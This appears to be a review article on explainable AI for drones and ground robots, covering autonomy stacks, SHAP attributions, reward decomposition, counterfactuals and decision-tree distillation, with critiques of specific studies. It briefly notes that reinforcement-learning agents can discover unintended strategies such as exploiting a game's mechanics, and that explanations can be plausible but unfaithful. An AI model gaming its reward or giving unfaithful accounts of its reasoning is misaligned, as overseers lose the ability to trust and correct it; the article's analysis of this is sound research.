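# Explainable AI for Drones and Unmanned Ground Vehicles: What Works Now and What Stands in the Way of Deployment

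## Autonomous drones and ground vehicles, and what explaining them means

An unmanned platform is a drone or ground vehicle with no person aboard. A person may pilot it remotely or supervise it, or it may act alone. Drones inspect power lines, survey farmland and deliver parcels, and armed forces also use them. Ground vehicles carry sensors and supplies over terrain without roads. Much of the software on these platforms now comes from machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on examples or simulated practice, and the rule it learns is stored in thousands or millions of numbers that nobody wrote. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to give people a usable account of what such software does. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to a program that DARPA, the US defense research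 agency, started in 2016.

Suppose a delivery drone is flying down a street and turns left, away from its route. The low sun has put a streak of glare across the camera image, and the drone's object detector has classified the streak as a cable. Nobody watching from the ground could know this, because a gust of wind, a position estimate that had drifted by several meters, or a real cable could produce the same turn.

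### From sensor to motor

A vehicle's autonomy stack is the set of programs that turn raw sensor readings into motor commands. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, divides this work into seeing, thinking and acting. The parts run at the same time but at different rates. On a four-rotor drone, object detection may process 30 camera frames a second and the planner may issue ten new paths, while the 3D map updates only twice. The flight controller, at the lowest level of the stack, makes around 200 corrections a second. The planner can therefore act on a map half a second old, so explaining a turn requires knowing which map the planner was using at that moment as well as what the camera recorded.

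Perception, the first part, turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, and machine learning has advanced furthest here. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source drone software that runs a neural network called YOLO on camera images and draws a labeled box around each object it detects. An off-road ground vehicle also has to judge which ground it can drive on. The one-fifth-scale truck in *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision network to classify vegetation and surface types, and ordinary geometry to build a height map from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

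Position estimation remains mostly conventional. Satellite positioning fails indoors, under trees and between tall buildings, so drones commonly combine a camera with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (2026) divides the main techniques into filters, which update a running estimate with each new measurement, and optimizers, which solve for the recent path that best fits the recent measurements. With both, small errors add up and the estimate drifts. *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (Novák, Petrlík and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that corrects the drift using a neural network, which finds the corners of the racing gates in the image, and a conventional estimator, which compares them with the gates' known positions.

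Such mixtures make it harder to tell which part caused an improvement or a failure. *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual Inertial Estimation?* (2026) surveys estimators that use learned guesses about motion, depth or sensor bias, and cautions against crediting an improvement to the learned part without checking where that part enters the estimator and which other quantities can shift to compensate. The same caution should apply to failures, because a filter can spread the error from one bad learned input across position, speed and sensor bias, so that none of the three looks obviously wrong.

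The planner decides where to go next. AlphaTruck uses model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. On each cycle it generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle and computes where each would take the truck over the next two seconds. It then assigns each a penalty for things like collisions and rough ground, and builds the next command mainly from the candidates with the lowest penalties. That search is conventional code, and an engineer can print out the candidates with their penalties. But the search increasingly relies on learned inputs. AlphaTruck can replace a simple geometric model of the vehicle with a network of about 600,000 parameters that predicts how the truck will respond. The field robot in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) also steers by MPPI, using terrain penalties that come from a network.

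Control, the last part, converts the chosen path into motor commands. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, documents the usual chain in its *Controller Diagrams*. An error in position sets a target velocity, and an error in velocity sets a target acceleration, which the software converts into thrust and tilt. An error in tilt then sets a rotation rate, and an error in rotation rate drives the motors. Each stage applies a few fixed, named gains, so an engineer can work out from the log why one motor sped up. Neural networks have also started to replace this chain. The controller in *VLN on the Fly* (2026) has only 2,084 parameters and runs directly on the flight controller. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page labels both of the autopilot's neural modules experimental.

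### One network instead of many parts

A policy is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into its next action. A modular stack splits this function across several programs, while an end-to-end policy uses one neural network that turns camera images into flight commands. Engineers train such a network either by having it imitate an expert or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward.

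There are decent engineering reasons for this approach. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *E2E-Fly* that skipping the intermediate computations cuts delay and keeps one module's error from propagating into the next. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that classical modules can perform poorly when estimation errors, delay and sensor noise compound. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), training everything jointly also lets perception and control adapt to each other.

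The label "end-to-end" covers quite different designs. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, use it for a controller that starts from a target position and replaces only the control chain. The policies of Sun and colleagues output total thrust and rotation rates, and conventional firmware works out the motor speeds. A claim to have explained an end-to-end drone therefore means little unless the reader knows what the learned system takes as input and what it outputs.

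An end-to-end policy, which maps images directly to commands, gives up the intermediate record that a modular stack keeps. If the delivery drone has a modular stack, an engineer can open the log and find the entry for a cable, with a time and a position. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), which concerns road vehicles, lists the ease of tracing an error to its module among the main benefits of modular design. *HEXAR* (2026) identifies the planned path as another intermediate signal that an explanation can use. In an end-to-end drone, the glare slightly shifts many internal values and the drone turns left, but there is no entry for a cable unless the designers trained the network to produce one.

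I would not lean too hard on that advantage.

 

Identifying the detector as the module at fault does not explain why the detector, a neural network, misclassifies glare as a cable. While building their truck, Rana and colleagues found that failures often involve interactions among algorithms, hardware, software and timing, which cannot be traced to a single module. Hand-designed interfaces between modules also discard context that a later stage might have needed.

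Many vehicles will probably combine learned policies with classical algorithms. Gammelli and colleagues note that classical algorithms are often used as safety layers around learned policies. One such layer is a runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified component that overrides the policy when the vehicle nears a safety limit. If the monitor caused a drone to turn, even a perfect explanation of the policy would not explain the turn.

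### The vocabulary of explanation

An interpretable model is one whose structure or internal quantities a person can read and understand, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree or a network that also outputs its position estimate in meters. A small model is not necessarily interpretable. The 2,084 parameters of that flight controller would fit on a few printed pages, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from reading them.

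A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that doesn't change the model that made the decision. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. SHAP is a family of such methods based on the Shapley value from game theory. A saliency map marks the image regions that most influenced the output. For the delivery drone, it might highlight the streak of glare. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different to change the decision. For example, the drone would have held its course without the streak.

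A decision tree can either fly the drone itself or imitate the network that does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes policies that are readable in themselves from readable surrogates, which imitate an opaque policy. Reading a tree that flies the drone shows how each decision is made, but a surrogate tree may be wrong about the particular turn being explained.

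Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one action, such as the left turn in this example, while a global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance that the drone turns away from any thin bright line above a certain length. Neither follows automatically from the other, so explaining a hundred individual turns well can still leave the general pattern unclear.

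*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Suppose the drone's software mistakes glare for a cable and steers away. The message "Avoiding a bird" would be plausible, because birds are common and drones do avoid them, but it would not be faithful, because the software computed nothing about a bird. "Avoiding a cable" would be faithful, even though no cable exists. It would also be more useful, because an operator who saw only glare in the video would know what the software got wrong.

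Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when legal consequences follow. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output is likely to sound sensible, with no guarantee of being faithful. The warning matters more as robots start to use language models that write out reasons before the robot acts. Gammelli and colleagues see the main difficulty with these models as keeping the stated reasons consistent with what the robot then does.

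### Who is asking, and when

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hold that whether a statement is an explanation depends on what the person receiving it already knows and is trying to do. They list questions that prompt people to seek explanations, including "How does it work?", "What will it do next?" and "Why didn't it do z?". With unmanned platforms, different people tend to ask these questions at different times.

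The engineer asks before deployment. One odd turn in a test matters mainly as a sign of a pattern, and the engineer has hours or days to rerun the flight with the sun higher, the camera tilted or the streak of glare painted out. A useful answer would be that the detector confuses long streaks of glare with cables when the sun is low, perhaps because the training images contained few evening scenes. This explanation is largely global and can be as technical as necessary, but it has to be faithful because the engineer will change the software based on it.

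The operator asks for an explanation during the mission, with only seconds to read it and possibly other drones to watch. A message such as "Cable detected 40 meters ahead, passing left, back on route in 15 seconds" would be enough, preferably shown beside the camera image. This explanation is local, meaning that it covers a single decision by the drone, and it includes what the drone will do next. It helps the operator with the one decision they face, whether to intervene. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) observes that operators' needs span flight control and network security, so no single format suits them all.

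The investigator asks for an explanation afterwards, for example because the drone clipped a balcony during the detour. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups accident investigators with regulators and insurers, separately from developers. To reconstruct the event, an investigator needs the recorded image, the detector's output and its time, the position estimate, the paths the planner rejected, the software version, and a record of whether a monitor or the operator stepped in. The message shown to the operator belongs in the same file as evidence of what the operator saw, but it cannot replace the log.

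A certifier also works from evidence that others have produced, but has to judge the design rather than one flight. The certifier must decide whether false cable detections are rare enough, and the resulting detours safe enough, across the operational domain, which is the stated terrain, weather, speed, airspace and traffic conditions in which the vehicle may operate. That judgement would form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards can make parts of this checkable. For example, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists IEEE P7001, which describes measurable and testable levels of transparency.

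### From simulation to routine operation

Evidence about a vehicle usually builds up in steps, and each adds something that the step before could not supply.

1. Simulation adds volume and safety: engineers can fly the same street thousands of times, under every angle of the sun, and break nothing.
2. Running the real flight software, or the real flight computer, inside a simulator adds the faults of the actual code and electronics, some of which, as PX4's *Hardware Simulation* page notes, a desktop computer may hide.
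3. A controlled outdoor test adds real light, wind, ground and sensor noise, at a site where the crew chooses the obstacles and can take over.
4. A field trial adds conditions that nobody arranged, in the kind of place and on the kind of task the vehicle is meant for.
5. Routine operation adds time, and with it rare events, worn parts and staff who did not build the system.

The main reason for going past the first step is the reality gap, the differences between a simulator and the world that make a system behave differently outside simulation. Rana and colleagues run the same navigation code in simulation and on the truck, but they still test on the truck because tire grip on dirt and vegetation depends on quantities that are hard to measure and vary from site to site. Panerati and colleagues argue that part of the gap comes from the connections between software and hardware components,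 where information gets lost, rather than from physics.

The term for the second step, "hardware in the loop", has two meanings. For PX4, it means running the normal firmware on a real flight controller that receives simulated sensor data. Sun and colleagues use it for a real drone flying in an empty space while a simulator feeds it images of virtual obstacles. Their version tests real flight dynamics and PX4's does not, but the images are artificial in both. Recorded data contains real images, but the vehicle cannot respond to them, so a recording cannot show what would have happened after a different turn.

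An explanation method has to pass through these stages too, and it may be at a different stage from its vehicle. A drone may have made deliveries for years while the software that explains its turns has only been run on a laptop, using recordings of past flights.

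## Simulation studies that explain a learned controller after training

Researchers who want to explain a learned controller usually train one in a simulator, then apply a separate explanation method to the trained network. This approach takes little effort and does not affect how well the network controls the vehicle. In the studies below, researchers trained the network with reinforcement learning.

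At each time step, the policy chooses an action based on the state, a set of numbers describing the situation, and the simulator returns a reward. The designers define the reward beforehand, for example as a small bonus for every meter gained toward the goal and a large penalty for a crash. Training then adjusts the network to increase the total reward over a whole flight, without anyone showing it how to get around an obstacle. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* that trial and error can therefore produce strategies no human operator would choose, such as exploiting the mechanics of a game. They want explanations partly as a check on such strategies.

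### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a group's winnings among the players of a game according to what each one adds. To explain a policy, researchers treat the inputs as the players and one output, such as the commanded speed, as the winnings. The score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when the network has only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change in output from adding *i*, taken over all orderings.

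Suppose a drone's policy has two inputs: an obstacle ahead, and a heading error, which is the angle between the drone's nose and its goal. With neither input the policy commands 3.7 m/s. With only the obstacle it commands 1.5, with only the heading error 3.1, and with both 1.3. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Change from the obstacle | Change from the heading error |
|---|---|---|
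| Obstacle, then heading error | 3.7 to 1.5 = −2.2 | 1.5 to 1.3 = −0.2 |
| Heading error, then obstacle | 3.1 to 1.3 = −1.8 | 3.7 to 3.1 = −0.6 |
| Average | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The scores add up to −2.4, which is exactly the difference between 3.7 and 1.3. This holds for any number of inputs and is a large part of the method's appeal. But readers can easily mistake a score for the effect of removing an input. Removing the obstacle and leaving the heading error would raise the command from 1.3 to 3.1 m/s, a gain of 1.8, whereas the obstacle's score is −2.0. The 0.2 difference arises because the score also averages in the obstacle's effect when there is no heading error, a situation that never occurred.

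Computing Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of subsets, and twenty inputs have more than a million. SHAP methods therefore approximate the values.

Engineers also have to decide what to substitute for an input they want to remove, because a network needs a number for every input. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) warn in *ReShap* that crude masking can create states unlike any the policy normally meets, which makes the scores unreliable. For example, a drone policy might receive a depth image full of nearby rock together with a position from an empty field. *ReShap* instead averages the policy's output over states that the policy does visit and that match the known inputs. The researchers tested this method on Atari games and a simple physics simulator, not on vehicles. In one set of Ms. Pac-Man runs, the agent only ever chose one action,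 and its SHAP scores were negligible. SHAP divides up differences in output, so it can explain almost nothing about an action that a policy always takes.

### A drone among boulders

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) applies SHAP to a neural network that flies a four-rotor drone around obstacles without building a map. Ten times a second, the network takes in a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance, and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle to the goal, the horizontal and vertical speed, and the rate of turn. It outputs a forward speed, a climb speed and a turn rate, which a conventional controller carries out.

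The drone trained in AirSim, a simulator built on the Unreal game engine, in a 200-by-200-meter area scattered with stones. Each flight started at the center, with a goal at a random point 70 meters away. The policy earned 10 points for reaching the goal and smaller rewards for progress toward it. Penalties included one for coming within five meters of an obstacle. Training took 200,000 time steps, or about 1,000 flights, and seven hours on a desktop computer. The success rate settled at about 75%. No one would deploy a policy that fails on roughly a quarter of its flights, which matters when judging the explanations of it.

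He and colleagues replaced absent inputs with values from a reference case in which the drone is not moving, the goal is 70 meters straight ahead, and the depth image shows no obstacles. A different reference would have produced different scores. In this case, the policy commanded 3.71 m/s forward, almost no climb, and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. SHAP explains only departures from those commands, so none of the explanations shows why the policy turns right when the goal is straight ahead and nothing is in the way.

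A separate SHAP score for each pixel of the depth image would be slow to compute and hard to read, so He and colleagues scored the network's activation maps instead. The early layers produce these maps from the image, and each is a coarse grid showing where one learned pattern appears. The network averages each map into a single number, and the later layers combine these numbers with the six state inputs to produce the commands. The researchers computed a SHAP score for each number, multiplied each map by its score and added the maps together. This method, which they call SHAP-CAM, produces a saliency map for each command, showing for example which regions of the image were associated with slowing down.

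An older method, Grad-CAM, builds its maps in much the same way but weights them by gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. He and colleagues object that a gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. For example, if a stone is so close that the drone is already braking as hard as it can, moving the stone an inch closer would change nothing, so a gradient method would assign the stone no influence on the braking. SHAP avoids this mistake by comparing the output with the stone to the output without it. However, its guarantee that the scores add up applies only to the averaged numbers, not to the regions of the finished heat map.

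The system also generates a short text. It compares each command with the reference command and describes it as higher, lower or about the same. He and colleagues show the results at three moments:

- At step 0 the text was to slow down, keep altitude and turn right. SHAP attributed both the slowing and the turn to the angle to the goal. The goal did lie off the drone's heading, so the turn makes sense.
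- At step 53 it was to slow down, climb and turn right, and the credit went to the image. The heat map marked the left edge of a stone. The separate activation maps gave more detail. A feature active along both edges of the stone contributed most to the slowing, and one covering the stone and some ground contributed to the climb. Another, active at the right edge with open space behind it, led to the right turn.
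- At step 89 the drone slowed, climbed and turned left, again because of the image.

The explanation of step 53 is the most persuasive of the three because a human pilot might also slow near a stone and steer for the open side. But it depends on researchers looking at a map and naming what they see. A feature that activates at the right edge of a stone in one image might respond to any sudden jump in distance, or to open ground.

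The wording is also a problem, because "slow down" means slower than 3.71 m/s, whatever the drone's current speed. At step 0 the drone had only just taken off, so an operator who read "slow down" would reasonably wonder what speed it was supposed to slow down from.

To examine the policy as a whole, He and colleagues pooled the scores from 20 flights (2,858 time steps). Image features had the most influence on forward speed, followed by the drone's current speed. The angle to the goal had the most influence on turning. The paper is inconsistent about climb, with image features ranked highest in the text and distance to the goal ranked highest in a figure caption. Plots of each input against its score showed that the score of the angle to the goal rose with the angle, while the score of the current turn rate fell as the turn rate grew. An engineer would write roughly the same relationships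 into a conventional steering controller, with one term to point the vehicle at the goal and another to stop it from swinging past. These patterns are probably the most useful result in the paper, because they describe how the policy behaves in general and would be hard to find by watching flights.

He and colleagues admit that some of the explanations made no sense. They attributed this to a policy that was not yet good enough, and planned to use the explanations to improve it. They may be right, but a senseless explanation can be either a faithful account of a bad policy or a bad account of a decent one, and the study provides no way to distinguish the two. The preprint reports no experiment that changed the inputs SHAP had singled out to see whether the command changed as the scores implied, and no test of the texts on the non-expert users they were meant for. He and colleagues also call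 feature attribution "pretty shallow" because it does not explain how the network combines its inputs.

The journal version, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (2021), has 222 citations in Scopus. Both versions report outdoor flights, but the explanations in the preprint all come from the simulator.

### Tunnels and laser scans

Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, also used AirSim and SHAP, but gave their drone much less information. Honeybees navigate largely by optic flow, the apparent motion of things across the field of view, in which near objects move faster than distant ones. The simulated drone received only the strength and direction of that motion at each point of a forward view. It had to fly through tunnels containing columns, at a fixed height and no more than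 2 m/s in either direction. It earned reward for each new bit of distance down the tunnel and lost a point for crashing.

The researchers trained four policies separately, each for about 85 minutes of simulated flight across six tunnels. They describe the policies as successful but don't give a success rate. They then recorded the optic flow from a few flights by one policy and computed SHAP scores for all four on those recordings. The edges of the nearest column, where the flow changes abruptly, had the highest scores. The middle of the column and the closest stretches of wall, where the flow is strong, also had high scores.

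All four policies showed this pattern, and Rajbhandari and colleagues conclude that it comes from the task and the kind of input rather than from chance in one training run. Repeating the training improved on explaining a single network, but the four shared a design, a reward and a set of tunnels, and the SHAP scores all came from the same recordings. If the scoring procedure itself favors sharp edges, it would mark the same edges for any network. The study does not report running the procedure on an untrained network, which would have helped settle this.

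The scores are also absolute values, so they measure how strongly a region such as an edge affected the command, but not whether it pushed the drone away or drew it closer. The researchers suggest that the policies steer away from strong flow and give extra weight to edges because a thin column might otherwise count for too little. That fits the flight paths but remains a hypothesis. They also suggest that real bees respond strongly to edges, because the drone's flight paths resemble the way bees fly.

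I see more promise in their plan to write an explicit control law based on the pattern and compare its SHAP scores with those of the trained policies.

 

A rule that an engineer can read, and that flies the same tunnels equally well, would be much better evidence than another heat map.

Remman and Lekkas, in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied SHAP to a policy that uses lidar to drive a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled ground robot. Because each lidar reading has a known direction, an engineer can compare its score with the object the beam hit. However, neighboring beams usually hit the same object, so if one reading is removed while the beams on either side still register a wall, the policy may hardly react. The altered scan is also one that no real room would produce. The network's first layer processes neighboring beams together,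 which suits the way the policy reads a scan but does not settle what value should replace a missing reading.

### Splitting the reward, and air combat

SHAP scores relate an action to what the vehicle sensed. Reward decomposition relates it to what the policy expects to gain. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a Q-value for each possible action, which is the total future reward the vehicle can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Ordinarily this is one number. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) starts from the observation that rewards usually fall into meaningful types, such as damage to the enemy and damage to allies in a strategy game. If designers keep the types separate, the network can learn a Q-value for each one:

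$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action and *c* the reward type. The vehicle still takes the action with the highest total, but an engineer can see how much each reward type contributes to that total.

Suppose a drone facing a cable can pass to the left or climb over it. For passing left, the network predicts +6 for progress, −1 for collision risk and −1 for energy, a total of 4. For climbing, it predicts +5, −0.5 and −3, a total of 1.5. The drone goes left, even though climbing has the lower predicted collision risk. Most of the 2.5-point gap comes from energy. An engineer who had assumed that safety decided such maneuvers would see that energy mattered more here, and might increase the collision penalty.

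Reward decomposition is not strictly a post-hoc method, because designers normally split the reward before training. The split seems to do little harm to learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that researchers first split rewards to make learning more efficient, and it reports comparable learning with and without the split in a simulated highway task. A more serious limitation is that the scores are predictions. A collision score near zero means that the network predicts few collisions, but if it is badly trained, the agent can still collide often. The scores also don't show which part of the scene led to the prediction. To address this, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* computes a separate saliency map for each reward type. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic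 Controllers* (2026) likewise combines reward decomposition with saliency maps and an analysis of the agent's trajectory.

Air combat suits these methods because a pilot can name the goals of a dogfight, such as pointing at the opponent, staying behind it and keeping the right distance. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed explanation methods for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several vehicles learn at once, and adapted a range of them to simulated air combat. They see the lack of explainability as an obstacle to using such systems in sensitive military settings and want to connect the tactics a network learns with reasoning a person can follow.

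Explaining a learned policy is harder when several aircraft act together. One aircraft may break off an attack because its policy has learned that a teammate usually takes over, and an explanation based only on the first aircraft's inputs could leave this out. Selmonaj and colleagues propose using explanations for strategic planning and military training, where errors are fairly tolerable because an instructor can discard an explanation that looks wrong. An operator supervising an armed drone in flight would need much stronger evidence that the explanation was right, and simulated combat alone cannot provide it.

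### Asking a robot why it turned left

A counterfactual explanation of a policy's action is a similar state in which the policy would have acted differently. Saulières's survey notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) states that researchers have applied them only in simplified environments such as Atari games and Gridworld, where an agent moves between the squares of a grid.

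*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) applies counterfactual explanations to a ground robot's policy. The researchers had noticed that their robot tended to turn left. They constructed an artificial laser scan with a box 2.5 meters ahead, for which the policy turned left, and had their algorithm generate 100 altered scans that would make it turn right. All 100 had obstacles only on the left, so the explanation is that the robot would have turned right if something had been blocking the left. The result was the same whether or not the algorithm favored scans close to the original.

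The researchers concede that this sounds obvious, but it is more informative than a heat map over the box, which would show that the box mattered but not why the policy chose that side. From the 100 scans, the policy appears to turn left by default when a box is in front of the robot. Counterfactuals are also easier to check than feature scores, because anyone with the network can feed it an altered scan and see which way it turns. It is harder to check whether the robot could ever encounter that scan, which is why the paper's title mentions realism.

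SHAP and counterfactuals don't show why the policy defaults to left, because they don't examine how it was trained. The training layouts may have favored that side, or chance early in training may have created a bias that nothing later corrected. A simple next step would be to swap left and right in the scan and see whether the robot still turns left.

### Where the simulator helps and where it doesn't

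These methods can already help an engineer find faults. Someone watching a few successful runs could easily miss quirks like the ground robot's preference for left or the steady right turn of He and colleagues' drone. Finding them required no hardware, and the engineer can correct the training and check again the same day.

Simulation would also allow a much better test of the explanations than most of this work attempts. A simulator can stop at step 53, delete the stone and continue from exactly the same position and speed. If the drone then speeds up and stops turning, the stone was the cause. This experiment is far harder on a real vehicle, because no two runs are identical. Yet neither AirSim study reports trying it. According to Hickling and colleagues, Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 earlier papers in 2021 and criticized their simplistic models, limited testing and explanations that overloaded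 people with information. The criticism about testing still applies to the tunnel study four years later.

The flight that He and colleagues follow from start to finish reaches its goal. An investigator would rather see the explanations from the quarter of flights that failed, to learn whether those explanations looked different in the seconds before a crash.

Other gaps come from the simulator. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated optic flow from the drone's true speed and distance to every surface. They left out the drone's rotation because it often affected the flow much more than forward motion did. A real drone would have to estimate all of this from a shaky camera image.

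Most of these explanations also cover only one time step. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly notes that feature scores do not summarize how a policy's priorities among wind, obstacles and other information shift during a flight. The method from He and colleagues is, by their account, fast enough to explain every command as the drone flies. At ten commands a second, it could produce up to 600 short texts a minute, far more than any operator could read.

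## Simulation studies of controllers built to be readable

Some of the SHAP explanations for He and colleagues' drone made no sense, and the study could not show whether the policy or the explanation was at fault. Engineers avoid this problem if they can read the policy itself, because there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a readable imitation of an opaque one. For drones and ground robots, researchers have tried if-then rules, decision trees, and software agents that record their reasons. Most of the measured results come from simulators, often from games and balancing tasks much simpler than flying.

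### Rules and fuzzy logic

An ordinary rule has a sharp edge. If a drone must turn away from any storm closer than five kilometers, it turns hard at 4.99 kilometers and not at all at 5.01. Fuzzy logic softens the edge by letting a statement be partly true. A storm three kilometers away might count as "near" to degree 0.75 and "far" to degree 0.25. In a Sugeno-type system, a common design, each rule *i* proposes a number *z* and has a strength *w*, which depends on how far its conditions hold. The output is the weighted average:

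$$z=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the drone's battery is also "high" to degree 0.6 and "low" to degree 0.4, and the system multiplies the degrees of conditions joined by "and":

| Rule | Strength | Proposed turn | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm near and battery high: turn wide | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 40° | 18° |
| Storm near and battery low: turn slightly | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 15° | 4.5° |
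| Storm far: hold course | 0.25 | 0° | 0° |

The strengths add up to 1, so the drone turns 22.5 degrees. No single rule sets that angle, but a reader can see that 18 of the degrees come from the first rule and that a fuller battery would have widened the turn.

*Evolving Rule-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Keneni, Kaur et al., 2019) uses a Sugeno-type fuzzy system to explain why a drone on a predefined mission leaves its planned path. The system shows its logic as if-then rules and was tested on data recorded from three missions. A test on recorded data cannot show how well a drone would fly if the rules controlled it. If the rules only imitate the software that steers the drone, they are a surrogate for that software.

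Legal requirements suit this approach because people have already written them as rules. *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (2024) encodes the conditions for a drone flight as a short logic program that assesses whether a route qualifies for clearance. The software then tries other combinations of settings, such as the pilot's license or the time of day, and shows the operator which changes would affect the result. These counterfactual explanations come from the same program that made the decision. In the paper's example, a special operations license makes clearance easier because it removes the requirement to keep the drone in sight.

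Hand-written rules become unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. If each input has three labels, such as "near", "medium" and "far", two inputs have nine combinations and seven have 2,187. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (2017), which concerns combat drones, calls a rule-based approach impractical partly for this reason. It adds that each rule depends on a specific set of sensors, so a sensor upgrade can force engineers to rewrite many rules. Software can learn the rules from data instead, but somebody still has to read them.

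### Distilling a network into a tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests, such as "Is the nearest obstacle closer than five meters?", in which every path ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so researchers usually train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its decisions, a process called policy distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an influential algorithm for this, VIPER. It works as follows:

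1. Run the trained network in the simulator and record every state along with the network's action.
2. Weight each state by how costly a mistake there would be.
3. Draw a training set from the record, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
5. Run the new tree in the simulator, look up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and add these pairs to the record.
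6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

Step 5 is needed because the tree makes mistakes, and a mistake can take the vehicle somewhere the network never went. Without this step, the record would contain no examples of how to recover.

The weight in step 2 comes from the Q-values described earlier:

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *V(s)* is the expected future reward from following the network in state *s*, and the second term is the expected future reward after the worst available action. For a drone in open air, these values might be 50 and 49, which gives a weight of 1. Just before a cable, they might be 40 and −60, which gives a weight of 100, so VIPER would sample that state 100 times as often as the open-air one.

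Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why counting mistakes is not enough to judge a policy. One policy differs from the best policy in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. VIPER's weighting of mistakes also produces smaller trees. On the Atari game Pong, an older algorithm that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967 nodes (each a test or an action at the end of a path) for a perfect score, while VIPER needed 769. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

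The results from Bastani and colleagues show how much the necessary size varies by task:

| Simulated task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | 31 | 0 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | 127 | 20 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a jointed "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the 31-node tree only draws with its opponent. On the half-cheetah, even a tree of almost 10,000 nodes scores slightly below the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024 and had a much larger gap on that task, with an average score of 5,023 against 8,898 for its network. On the cart and pole, its tree scored 488 against 500.

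Part of the reason is that running requires smoothly varying forces, but a standard tree can output only as many different commands as it has end points. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network can hold a pole perfectly upright, but a tree that switches between fixed levels of force does not. The paper therefore measures how far the pole swings and how often the force changes direction. Low-level flight control is probably more like the half-cheetah task than Pong, so trees look better suited to choosing a maneuver than to driving the motors.

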